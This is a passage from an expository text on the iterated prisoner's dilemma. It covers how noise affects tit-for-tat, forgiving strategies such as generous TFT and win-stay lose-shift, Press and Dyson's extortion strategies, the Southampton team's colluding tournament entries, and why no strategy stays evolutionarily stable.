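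Glynatsi and colleagues also looked for traits the winners shared. Axelrod had advised players to be nice, to reciprocate, not to envy the opponent's score and not to be too clever. The new results support reciprocity, and also niceness, at least when errors are absent or matches are long. But clever strategies often won, and it helped to be "a little bit envious", meaning willing to exploit some opponents. Winners also tended to cooperate about as often as the average entrant in their field. The researchers suggest that this may explain TFT's early success, because a strategy that copies its opponents will cooperate about as often as they do.

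The re-run of Axelrod's second tournament fits this explanation only loosely. TFT cooperated in 92 per cent of its moves, while the field averaged 75 per cent. TFT matched its opponents' rate of cooperation, but they cooperated with it much more than with each other. The winner of the 272-strategy tournament also cooperated more than average, at 76 per cent compared with 63 per cent.

Matching the average rate of cooperation is not enough, either. A program that cooperated in a random three-quarters of its rounds would match the average of Axelrod's second field, but it would earn only about 2.7 points a round against TFT instead of 3, and about a quarter of a point against Grim once Grim had started to retaliate. Successful strategies cooperate with opponents who reciprocate and defect against those who don't, and their overall rate of cooperation mostly results from those choices.

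### How far TFT's record carries

In their paper, Knight and his co-authors call TFT remarkably robust because it usually kept first place in the tournaments with added strategies, as long as the original programs made up most of the field. But in a blog post with the same title as the paper, Knight (2025) says that the result shows "quite the opposite" of strength. He thinks that Axelrod's field happened to suit TFT and that generalising from it is a mistake.

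Both conclusions are compatible with the data, but the first covers a narrow range of conditions. Even with four newcomers, 63 of the 67 entrants were Axelrod's. Those tournaments show that TFT's victory did not depend on the exact list of entrants, and that a few outsiders seldom displace it in a cooperative field. They don't show how TFT would do if most of its opponents were different. In the field of 272, less than a quarter of the programs were Axelrod's, and TFT finished outside the top sixteen.

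The trained strategies have the same limitation. When the researchers added each of the 209 library strategies to Axelrod's field, where TFT became famous, none of them won. One of the 209 was EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, a lookup table that easily beat TFT in a field made up mostly of library strategies.

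## What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the moves they chose. People and animals sometimes make mistakes, such as failing to recognise a friend and treating him as a stranger. Game theorists model such mistakes as noise, a small probability that a player makes the opposite of the intended move. Even a little noise seriously harms the performance of tit-for-tat (TFT), mostly in matches between two TFT players.

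### The retaliation loop

Suppose two TFT players, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by mistake in round two.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | D (mistake) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0 | 5 |

In round three, B retaliates while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then retaliates in turn, and they continue to take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round, half a point less than if both had kept cooperating.

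Only another mistake can end the loop. In round six, A intends to defect and B intends to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, both players cooperate from then on. If B defects by mistake, both keep defecting, for 1 point each per round, until a further mistake returns them to the loop.

To see how much time they spend in each situation, it helps to think of the match as two separate chains of copied moves. A's move in round one determines B's in round two, which determines A's in round three. The other chain starts with B's first move. A mistake switches one chain from cooperation to defection or back, and the chain stays that way until its next mistake. Over a long match, each chain therefore spends half its time on cooperation and half on defection. The mistakes in one chain have nothing to do with those in the other, so each of the four possible outcomes takes up a quarter of the rounds.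 The average payoff is

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

With noise, two tit-for-tat (TFT) players average 2.25 points each per round in the long run. This is 25 per cent less than the 3 points from unbroken cooperation, and the same as two players would earn by tossing coins. Any amount of noise leads to the same long-run average, but the amount affects how quickly the players approach it. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, two TFT players still earn about 29 of the 30 points each would get from unbroken cooperation in a match expected to last ten rounds. Over 151 rounds, the average length in Axelrod's second tournament, they earn about 2.5 a round.

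The calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, also considers mistakes that only turn cooperation into defection. For example, a player who wants to help may have no money, but one who wants to refuse is unlikely to help by accident. Then no mistake can repair a chain, so two TFT players eventually defect in every round and earn 1 point each. Two Grim players reach the same result with either kind of noise, because a single accidental defection makes both defect forever.

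Noise also breaks the tie between TFT and unconditional cooperation (ALLC). When an ALLC player defects by mistake against a TFT player, the TFT player retaliates once and both return to cooperating, because the ALLC player doesn't retaliate. When mistakes are rare, an ALLC player in a population of TFT players averages nearly 3 points a round, while the TFT players average 2.25.

### Forgiving some defections

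Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) limits the damage from mistakes by forgiving some defections. It always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability after the opponent defects. A higher probability ends retaliation sooner, but if it is too high, defecting against GTFT becomes profitable.

Call the probability of forgiveness q. There are two ways to exploit it:

- **Defecting once.** A player who defects against a cooperating GTFT player gains T − R = 2 points. If she then returns to cooperation, she meets retaliation with probability 1 − q, which costs her R − S = 3 points. The defection doesn't pay if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3.
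- **Defecting always.** A constant defector earns 5 when GTFT forgives and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4q. This is no more than the 3 points from cooperation if q is at most 1/2.

GTFT uses the highest probability that meets both conditions:

q = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)) = min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3.

The Swedish scientist Per Molander had already arrived at one-third in the early 1980s, according to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*.

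When one of two GTFT players defects by mistake, the other forgives one time in three and otherwise retaliates. The first player forgives that retaliation with the same probability. A mistake leads to two further defections on average before cooperation resumes. With 1 per cent noise, two GTFT players average about 2.97 points a round over a long match.

GTFT's generosity lowers its score against ALLD. It earns 0 in the third of rounds where it cooperates and 1 in the others, an average of 0.67, where TFT would average 1. The defector's average rises from 1 to 2.33.

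Forgiveness also has to be unpredictable. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores an isolated mistake. Axelrod found that it would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, and it finished 24th because some of the new programs defected every other round, which never triggered its retaliation. An opponent who does this averages 4 points a round and leaves tit-for-two-tats with 1.5. Against GTFT, defecting every other round earns an average of 3, no better than always cooperating.

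### Win-stay, lose-shift

A second repair uses a player's own last move as well as her opponent's. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. So it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different ones.

Suppose one of two WSLS players defects by mistake. She earns 5, so she defects again. The other earns 0, so he switches to defection. Both earn 1 in the next round, so both switch back to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection.

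WSLS recovers faster than GTFT on average, but loses more points in the process. Each player loses 2 points in the round of mutual defection, compared with an average of only half a point in a round of one-sided defection. With 1 per cent noise, two WSLS players average about 2.95 points a round, slightly less than two GTFT players.

The table gives long-run averages per round when mistakes are rare.

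| Strategy | Against itself | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | ALLD's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.25 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GTFT | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| WSLS | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |

WSLS does well against ALLC because ALLC never punishes a mistaken defection. The defection earns WSLS 5, so it keeps defecting until another mistake by either player returns it to cooperation. WSLS spends half the match cooperating and half defecting, and averages 4 per round, while ALLC averages 1.5.

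WSLS does worse against ALLD than either of the others. It alternates between cooperating, which earns it 0 and ALLD 5, and defecting, which earns each of them 1.

With these payoffs, a defector in a population of WSLS players averages (T + P)/2 = 3, the same as the R = 3 that WSLS players earn from each other. WSLS needs R to be larger than (T + P)/2 to keep defectors out, so T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 are a borderline case. In a match of ten expected rounds without noise, the defector earns slightly more, 31.1 points to the 30 that WSLS players earn from each other, because it gets 5 in the first round. It also does better in an endless match with 1 per cent noise, averaging 2.985 to their 2.951.

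The condition becomes b > 2c in the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) gives this threshold for WSLS.

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, calculated the threshold's effect in a population of 100 players with 1 per cent noise. New players could use any of the 16 rules that give a definite reply to each combination of the two players' last moves. When cooperators gave up less than the threshold, the population used WSLS 26 per cent of the time and ALLD 11 per cent. When they gave up more, it used WSLS 8 per cent of the time and ALLD 27 per cent.

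A more cautious version of WSLS cooperates after mutual defection with a probability below 1. With the payoffs used here and a probability of 0.9, a constant defector averages about 2.9 points a round and no longer gains by defecting. But as Baek and colleagues point out, players using this version take longer to recover from their own mistakes.

### When players take turns

WSLS also depends on both players moving at the same time. If they take turns, as people do when they exchange favours, each replies to a slightly different history. Suppose A defects by mistake. B defects in reply, and A, having seen two defections, cooperates. A's cooperation makes B's defection a win, so B defects again. The moves then repeat as defect, defect, cooperate until someone makes another mistake. Two TFT players do even worse, because each keeps copying the other's defection.

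A rule called firm-but-fair avoids this by defecting only when its own last move was to cooperate and the opponent's was to defect. After A's mistake, B defects once, then A cooperates again, and so does B.

Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, analysed all strategies that depend only on each player's latest move. They proved that when players take turns and make mistakes, a strategy can support full cooperation in equilibrium only if it chooses at random after mutual defection. GTFT and a partly random version of firm-but-fair meet this requirement, but WSLS does not. In their simulations with a benefit three times the cost, cooperative players tended to cooperate about two-thirds of the time after mutual defection.

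### Nowak and Sigmund's simulations

GTFT and WSLS do well once other players are willing to cooperate, but neither is good at starting cooperation among defectors. In long matches with rare mistakes, TFT averages 1 point a round against ALLD and 2.25 against itself, while ALLD averages 1 against both, so even a small group of TFT players outscores the defectors around it. GTFT outscores ALLD only when it makes up more than a third of a population of the two, and WSLS never does with these payoffs.

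In 1991, Sigmund and his former student Martin Nowak began testing whether evolution would lead to generous strategies, and they published the results the following year. Their simulated population had 100 strategies, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and after the opponent defected. High-scoring strategies grew in share, and unsuccessful ones disappeared.

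The two men told Discover that generous strategies won their first trials, but only because a faulty random number generator had produced TFT too often. When Nowak corrected it, evolution consistently led to ALLD. After two weeks of getting this result, they found that making TFT just 1 per cent of the starting population reversed it.

Defectors still dominated for about 100 generations, because most of the random strategies were easy to exploit. As those strategies died out, the defectors had fewer players to exploit and TFT spread. But TFT players kept losing points by retaliating against each other in loops, so GTFT replaced them and was firmly established by about generation 300. Sigmund describes TFT as "a pivot, rather than a target" of this process. In his account, usually only the three starting strategies closest to ALLD, TFT and GTFT matter.

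The strategy that made cooperation possible did not last, and which strategy did last depended on 1 per cent of the starting population. The simulation left out WSLS because it included only strategies that react to nothing but the opponent's last move.

Nowak and Sigmund removed that restriction in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). They again simulated mixed populations of strategies that cooperate with various probabilities, but this time mutation introduced new strategies. WSLS was unexpectedly successful, which they attribute to its ability to correct occasional mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators.

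The second ability protects a WSLS population. An ALLC player in a population of GTFT players averages 3, the same as they do, so selection does little to stop unconditional cooperators from accumulating and letting defectors invade. In a population of WSLS players, an ALLC player averages only 1.5, so selection removes unconditional cooperators. If players give up little enough by cooperating and mistakes are rare enough, WSLS is even evolutionarily stable.

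### The second tournament with mistakes

A tournament field doesn't change in response to the results, so exploitative programs stay in it however badly they do. Knight and colleagues reran the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that any move would flip. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, while TFT's fell from 92 to 70 per cent, and TFT lost first place. Borufsen's k42r, which has extra rules that help it escape from alternating retaliation and mutual defection, finished 10th, ahead of TFT.

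However, more forgiveness did not generally help. The winner cooperated on only 61 per cent of its moves, slightly less than the average program, and programs that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better. In Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation, by contrast, GTFT spread only after the defectors had declined. In a fixed field, uncooperative programs do not decline, so a forgiving program loses points to them in every tournament.

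Knight and colleagues caution that the test is not entirely fair to the original entrants, because Axelrod's rules didn't include noise. Many entrants would probably have added ways to correct errors if they had expected noise. Even so, some of their programs did well. In the combined field of 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's programs came 16th without noise, 5th with 1 per cent noise and 3rd with 5 per cent. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of the more elaborate entries were too complex for the cooperative field of 1980, where their extra rules were of little use.

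## Strategies that exploit opponents and entries that work as a team

ALLD can't lose a match, but in the long run it earns only 1 point a round against tit-for-tat (TFT), because it gives its opponent no reason to cooperate. In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described strategies that can't lose a long match either, but the opponent scores highest against them by cooperating. The player using these strategies gets most of the resulting gain.

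Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, call these zero-determinant strategies. Each one looks only at the previous round and forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. The best-known kind is extortion. An extortioner enforces

own payoff − P = χ × (opponent's payoff − P),

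where P = 1 is the payoff from mutual defection and χ (the Greek letter chi) is a number above 1 that she chooses. If χ is 3, she gains 3 points over mutual defection for every point that her opponent gains.

### How one player can fix the relation

The table shows Press and Dyson's example for χ = 3. A "gain" is a player's payoff in the last round minus 1.

| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Chance that she cooperates next | Change from her last move | Her gain minus 3 × his gain |
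|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| C, D | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| D, C | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In the third column, cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0. The change in every row is exactly 1/26 of the figure in the last column.

A chance of cooperating always lies between 0 and 1, so over a whole match the changes add up on average to something between −1 and 1. The figures in the last column therefore add up on average to something between −26 and 26, even in a match of a million rounds. Per round that is practically nothing, so her average gain is three times his. The opponent's choices affect how often each row occurs, but not this result. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives the general version of the argument. Press and Dyson's own proof used determinants,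 a tool of matrix algebra, which is where the name comes from.

A match with an expected length of ten rounds is too short for the relation to hold, so the payoffs below are long-run averages per round.

TFT belongs to the same family, with χ = 1. Its chance of cooperating falls by 1 after it cooperates with a defector, rises by 1 after it defects against a cooperator, and otherwise does not change. Each change equals one-fifth of TFT's payoff minus its opponent's, so the two earn the same in the long run.

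Another member of the family fixes the opponent's average payoff. A player who cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes in the table gives every opponent, including ALLC and ALLD, an average of exactly 2. By choosing other probabilities, she can set the opponent's average anywhere from 1 to 3, but she can't set her own average this way.

A longer memory doesn't help an opponent avoid exploitation. Press and Dyson proved that against a player who remembers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory gets the same average result as some strategy that also remembers only the last round.

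Press found the first of these strategies by accident. In an online exchange about the paper, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), he recalls that his search program kept crashing. The program relied on a player's strategy always affecting the player's own score, which was false at the points where it crashed. He showed the problem to Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later.

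### Opponents who adapt

Against ALLC, the extortioner in the table cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73, and ALLC averages (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or 1.91. The extortioner's gain of 30/11 is three times ALLC's 10/11.

ALLC is nevertheless a best response to the extortioner. Because the relation ties their gains together, her opponent can raise his own payoff only by raising hers three times as much. If he always defects, both end up with 1. Press and Dyson simulated opponents who changed their probabilities of cooperating in small steps that raised their own scores, against an extortioner with χ = 5. The opponents differed in how easily they could change each probability. Every opponent ended up giving her the maximum score of 3.94, while scoring 1.59 himself. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, but they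 found no exception.

As χ grows, the extortioner's best possible payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, while the opponent's approaches 1, which the opponent can get by defecting anyway.

An opponent who realises that the extortioner could change her strategy can instead refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. With χ = 3, if he refuses completely, he loses 0.91 points a round and she loses 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But refusal works only if she is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", he loses points without getting better terms.

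Extortion has earned less than generosity in some experiments with people and more in others. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) paired each participant with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored all their human opponents but earned less than the generous co-players, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners even though this lowered their own payoffs. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the matches were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The two results are compatible with Press and Dyson's account, since people have little reason to hold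 out for better terms from a program that will never offer them.

### Extortioners among other players

In a population, extortioners also meet opponents who don't give in, including each other. If two extortioners with χ = 3 meet, each one's gain must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both earn 1. The gains must also be zero when an extortioner meets TFT, because TFT makes them equal while the extortioner makes hers three times as large. If an extortioner and a TFT player start by cooperating, they reach permanent mutual defection after about nine rounds on average.

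| Strategy | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.91 |
| ALLD | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Extortioner (χ = 3) | 3.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let x be the share of ALLC in the population and z the share of TFT. Compared with TFT, an extortioner gains 41/11 − 3 = 8/11 of a point against ALLC and loses 2 points against TFT. The other two columns make no difference. She therefore outscores TFT only if

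(8/11)x > 2z, or x > 2.75z.

Extortion beats TFT only where unconditional cooperators outnumber TFT players by more than 2.75 to 1. ALLD needs a ratio of just over 1 to 1 to beat TFT, and it does at least as well as extortion against every strategy in the table. Unlike ALLD, extortion can lead an opponent to cooperate, but these four opponents never change their behaviour.

The biologists Stewart and Plotkin tested the new strategies in their 2012 tournament, which had 19 entries. Their extortioner, EXTORT-2, used χ = 2. Axelrod-Python records that it came second by matches won and 18th by average score. The winner by average score was ZDGTFT-2, a zero-determinant strategy that came only 16th by wins. It enforces

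own payoff − 3 = 2 × (opponent's payoff − 3).

Whenever the pair falls short of full cooperation, ZDGTFT-2 loses twice as much as its opponent. Two copies of it earn 3 each. Generous tit-for-tat came second by score and 18th by wins.

The usual models of selection reward a strategy's average payoff against the whole population, and by that measure the generous strategy did better. In the exchange with Press, Dyson read the results as showing that "cooperation loses and defection wins" because he measured evolutionary success by the number of wins. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found a similar split between wins and scores among 204 strategies. Those with the most wins behaved extortionately, while the top scorers extorted weaker entries but not each other.

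### Extortion as a stepping stone

A strategy that eventually loses can still affect which strategy replaces it. Extortioners earn the same as defectors in a population of ALLD, so a few can spread there by chance. Once extortioners are common, cooperators do better than they do, because an ALLC player earns 1.91 against an extortioner, while extortioners earn only 1 against each other. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) earns about 1.45 against an extortioner but only 0.5 against ALLD.

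Hilbe and colleagues simulated this process in the donation game. With only ALLD and WSLS available, the population spent most of its time defecting. Adding either extortioners or TFT shifted the balance towards WSLS. Extortion was never the most common strategy. WSLS players cooperate with each other and earn 3, more than the 2.36 an extortioner earns from them. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (2014), Szolnoki and Perc call extortion a "Trojan horse" in populations where players interact only with their neighbours.

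Very small populations are an exception. In a population of two, a WSLS player has no other WSLS player to cooperate with, and an extortioner outscores it by 2.36 to 1.45. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that WSLS always has the higher payoff once the population is larger than 1 + χ, or at least five players for χ = 3. When they let players use any strategy based on the last round, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) likewise found that generous strategies replace extortioners in large populations.

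Extortion can also last if the players come from two separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, because host extortioners then never meet each other. But once the microbes have adapted by cooperating, a host would do even better by switching from extortion to ALLD. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, neither side could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts were slow to abandon extortion and ended up with more than 90 per cent of the gains from cooperation.

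Extortioners in a single population would need some way to avoid extorting one another. According to *The Art of War*, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable but can succeed if they identify their opponents and treat each kind differently.

### The Southampton team

Programs from the same designer can recognise one another by playing prearranged moves. In 2004 Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised a tournament for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book and invited researchers to submit more than one entry. A team from the University of Southampton took the first three places.

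*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains the method behind the Southampton entries. Each program begins a match with a fixed sequence of moves, a code word that lets teammates recognize each other. One program is the team leader, and the others are ordinary members.

- **Two ordinary members** cooperate for the rest of the match.
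- **A leader and an ordinary member** play so that the leader always defects and the member always cooperates. The leader earns 5 a round and the member 0.
- **An ordinary member and an outsider** play on with the member always defecting, which lowers the outsider's score.
- **A leader and an outsider** play an ordinary match. In the version that Rogers and colleagues tested, the leader offers two rounds of cooperation and then plays TFT.

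The code word has to be long enough to distinguish teammates from strangers. An opponent who moves at random has a 1 in 32 chance of matching a five-move code and a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a ten-move one. But a longer code uses up more of the match, and mistakes are more likely to garble it. If each move has a 10 per cent chance of flipping, a five-move code comes out right 59 per cent of the time and a ten-move code 35 per cent.

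Rogers and colleagues treated this as a problem of sending a message over an unreliable line. They used error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recognise a code word even when a few of its moves are wrong. They tested teams of two to five programs against 18 standard strategies and found that the best code length didn't depend on the size of the team or the number of competitors. A team making up less than 15 per cent of the field was usually large enough to be effective.

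Recognition also protects a team from the retaliation loops that hurt TFT. Teammates that have identified each other don't retaliate, so an accidental defection affects only one round. Southampton's entries won the noisy tournaments in both 2004 and 2005.

Slany and Kienreich ran a rival team from Graz, Austria, which entered OmegaTitForTat and ADEPT. Their paper, *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the leading scores from the 2004 tournament without noise.

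| Rank | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN (Southampton) | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS (Southampton) | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL (Southampton) | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | 100,604 |
| 6 | ADEPT (leader of a Graz team) | 96,291 |

The Southampton team made up roughly a quarter to a half of the entries, depending on the account. Slany and Kienreich count 112 of the 223 entries under the name of Gopal Ramchurn, a member of the team, but aren't sure that all 112 worked together. Glynatsi and Knight give 60 entries out of 233.

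Its presence also affected the ranking of the other entries. Slany and Kienreich attribute Grim's high place to the many programs that defected against every outsider. Grim always defects after an opponent's first defection, while OmegaTitForTat, a more forgiving relative of TFT, loses points by trying to restore cooperation. But Grim finished only 7 points ahead, and it had played about 0.9 per cent more rounds.

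The number of helpers can matter more than the skill of the leader. In a 200-round match, a helper gives up to 1,000 points to its leader but only about 200 to a competitor that defects in return. Slany and Kienreich had submitted more than 10,000 clones to help another of their leaders, but the organisers accepted just one. They calculated that 100 extra clones would have raised ADEPT from 96,291 points to 196,291, against 137,057 for StarSN.

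### Whether the team won

Southampton's top entries owed their places partly to teammates that did very badly. *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes a press report that mentions "a load of utter failures at the bottom of the table". Commenting on Bertram's *Iterated PD* (2004), the economist John Quiggin objected that the claim of victory depends on the measure used.

The difference between the two measures can be large. Suppose a tournament has one leader, nine ordinary members and 90 TFT players, and no player makes mistakes. The average payoffs per round below leave out the opening code and matches between a player and its own copy.

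| Player | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | (9 × 5 + 90 × 3)/99 | 3.18 |
| TFT player | (1 × 3 + 9 × 1 + 89 × 3)/99 | 2.82 |
| Ordinary member | (1 × 0 + 8 × 3 + 90 × 1)/99 | 1.15 |
| Whole team | (3.18 + 9 × 1.15)/10 | 1.35 |

The leader comes first, but the team's average is less than half of TFT's. If all ten had played TFT, everyone would have averaged 3. Compared with that, the leader gains 0.18 and each of the other nine loses 1.85. Most of the team's loss comes from defecting against 90 players who would have cooperated. Some of it comes from the sacrifices, because the leader and a member together earn 5 points in a round where they could have earned 6.

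Critics also questioned whether the method was legitimate. Glynatsi and Knight quote the complaint that it "violates the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma", since the two prisoners aren't supposed to communicate. The team had not broken the rules, which invited multiple entries, and its programs could communicate only through their moves. The University of Southampton (2004) presented collusion as the entry's achievement, and team member Nick Jennings said they had looked at the game in a more realistic environment. Slany and Kienreich similarly argue that in real life, how people treat each other often depends on how they are related.

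Every strategy that responds to its opponent uses moves as information, including TFT when it retaliates, so the complaint about communication is weak. A better objection is that the ordinary members weren't designed to score points for themselves. The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are supposed to represent what each player wants, and a program that gives up 3 points so that another can gain 2 isn't playing for its own payoff. The result shows that a coordinated group can put one of its members at the top of a table, but not that the leader's own way of playing was better than TFT. In the version that Rogers and colleagues tested, the leader played TFT against programs outside its group.

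Banning teams is difficult. Slany and Kienreich entered a second, secret team in 2004 under the invented name Constantin Ionescu, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. In 2005 the secret team's leader came fifth in the main league, while the leader of their open team won it with 20 helpers in a field of 192. That year's tournament also had a league for single entries. Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-scoring programs there of helping the winner, APavlov, until they saw that the same two had also helped their own entry, OmegaTitForTat. They concluded that the two programs probably weren't part of a team. Both leading strategies tried to repair cooperation after mistakes, and the moves they used happened to trigger exploitable behaviour in the two low scorers. Slany and Kienreich prove that no procedure can determine, for every set of programs, whether they are colluding.

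### Recognition that nobody designed

Selection can produce similar signals without a designer. Vincent Knight and colleagues reported in a 2017 study, listed in the Cardiff University thesis *Understanding responses to environments for the Prisoners Dilemma*, that ways of recognising one's own kind emerged in the Moran process. This process models a finite population in which a copy of one member, chosen according to payoff, replaces another at each step.

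Selection can favour recognition. Suppose a strategy defects on the first move and cooperates on the second. After that, it always cooperates with anyone who opened the same way and always defects against anyone else. In a population where nearly everyone uses this strategy, its players average 3. A rare TFT or ALLD player averages 1 and a rare ALLC player averages 0, so selection removes all three. Selection does not remove ALLC in this way from a population of TFT players.

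The same strategy has trouble spreading when it is rare. A single copy in a population of TFT players averages 1, while the TFT players average 3. It outscores TFT only when it makes up more than half of the population. Rare mistakes lower that threshold to about 38 per cent, because they reduce TFT's average against itself to 2.25 but barely change the scores between copies that have recognised each other.

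Its other weakness is that outsiders can copy the opening moves. A newcomer that opens with the right two moves and then always defects earns nearly 5 a round, while the residents earn 3 from each other. Rogers and colleagues gave their leader and ordinary members different code words to make it harder for an outsider to exploit the ordinary members. A population could instead keep checking its partners after the opening and retaliate against those who defect, but then an accidental defection could set off retaliation between two of its own members.

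## Why no strategy stays on top under selection

Selection removes newcomers that earn less than the residents, but not those that earn exactly the same. Every strategy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can be joined by such equal-earning newcomers. They can build up by chance until the population can no longer keep out a strategy it used to defeat.

### Evolutionary and neutral stability

Write V(S, M) for the expected score of strategy S in a match against strategy M. S is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if one of these conditions holds for every other strategy M:

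- V(S, S) > V(M, S), so the newcomer scores less against the residents than they do.
- V(S, S) = V(M, S), so the newcomer ties, but V(S, M) > V(M, M).

*Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) uses an equivalent definition, in which each newcomer faces an invasion barrier. The residents outscore the newcomer as long as its share of the population is below that barrier. ALLD faces a high barrier in a population of tit-for-tat (TFT) players. If defectors make up a share y of the population, TFT players average 30 − 21y and defectors average 14 − 4y, so TFT players score higher until y reaches 16/17, about 94 per cent.

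TFT has no such barrier against ALLC, which always ties with it, so TFT is not an ESS. It meets a weaker standard, neutral stability, which requires only V(S, M) ≥ V(M, M) when the newcomer ties. A newcomer can earn 30 against TFT only by cooperating in every round. It then also cooperates with its own copies, so it earns no more from them than TFT earns from the newcomer.

Other strategies have the same problem. Every strategy specifies moves for situations that never arise when its own players meet, and a newcomer that differs only in those situations earns the same as the residents. For example, ALLC differs from TFT only in how it responds to defection, and nobody defects in a population of the two, so both earn the same. If any strategy can appear as a newcomer, no strategy is an ESS, a result that *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* credits to Reinhard Selten and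 Peter Hammerstein.

### From tit-for-tat to defection

In a population of TFT players, the number of ALLC players changes only by chance, a process called neutral drift. Suppose one ALLC player appears among 900 players in the Moran process. The expected number of ALLC players stays at one, so the chance that they reach 400 before dying out is 1 in 400. Most ALLC lineages die out, but mutation keeps starting new ones.

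Let x be the share of ALLC, with TFT making up the rest. Both strategies earn 30, while a rare defector earns

50x + 14(1 − x) = 14 + 36x.

ALLD does better than the others once x exceeds 16/36, or 4/9. This invasion is indirect because ALLD can't spread among TFT players until the neutral mutant ALLC has become common.

Having the advantage doesn't guarantee that ALLD will take over. Defectors get their extra points from ALLC players, who lose more to them than TFT players do. As defectors spread, TFT therefore gains on ALLC. In the replicator dynamics, with shares x of ALLC, y of ALLD and z of TFT, the defectors eventually die out if

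16z > 2x + y

and take over if 16z is smaller than 2x + y. The reason is that each generation multiplies the difference 16z − 2x − y by a positive number, (30x + 10y + 30z) divided by the average score, so its sign never changes.

In the population of 60 per cent ALLC, 10 per cent ALLD and 30 per cent TFT, ALLD scores highest by more than 7 points, but it eventually dies out because 16z (4.8) is greater than 2x + y (1.3). ALLD grows to about half of the population in 12 generations, then declines as it runs short of ALLC players to exploit. The population ends up with about 91 per cent TFT and 9 per cent ALLC.

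Rare defectors take over a mixture of TFT and ALLC only if ALLC's share is above 8/9. If that share starts between 4/9 and 8/9, the defectors spread for a while and then disappear, leaving fewer ALLC players than before.

### From defection to cooperation

*No Strategy Can Win* also describes a path in the other direction. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Among ALLD players it never sees cooperation, so it defects throughout and earns 10, as they do. It can therefore drift into their population.

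A strategy that starts cooperation can then invade. One example cooperates in the first two rounds, whatever its opponent does, and copies the opponent after that. It earns 8.1 against ALLD, which exploits it twice. Against suspicious TFT it earns 0 in round one, but suspicious TFT copies its cooperation in round two, and both cooperate from then on. That brings it 27 points. If suspicious TFT has a share s and ALLD makes up the rest, the newcomer outscores both when

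27s + 8.1(1 − s) > 10,

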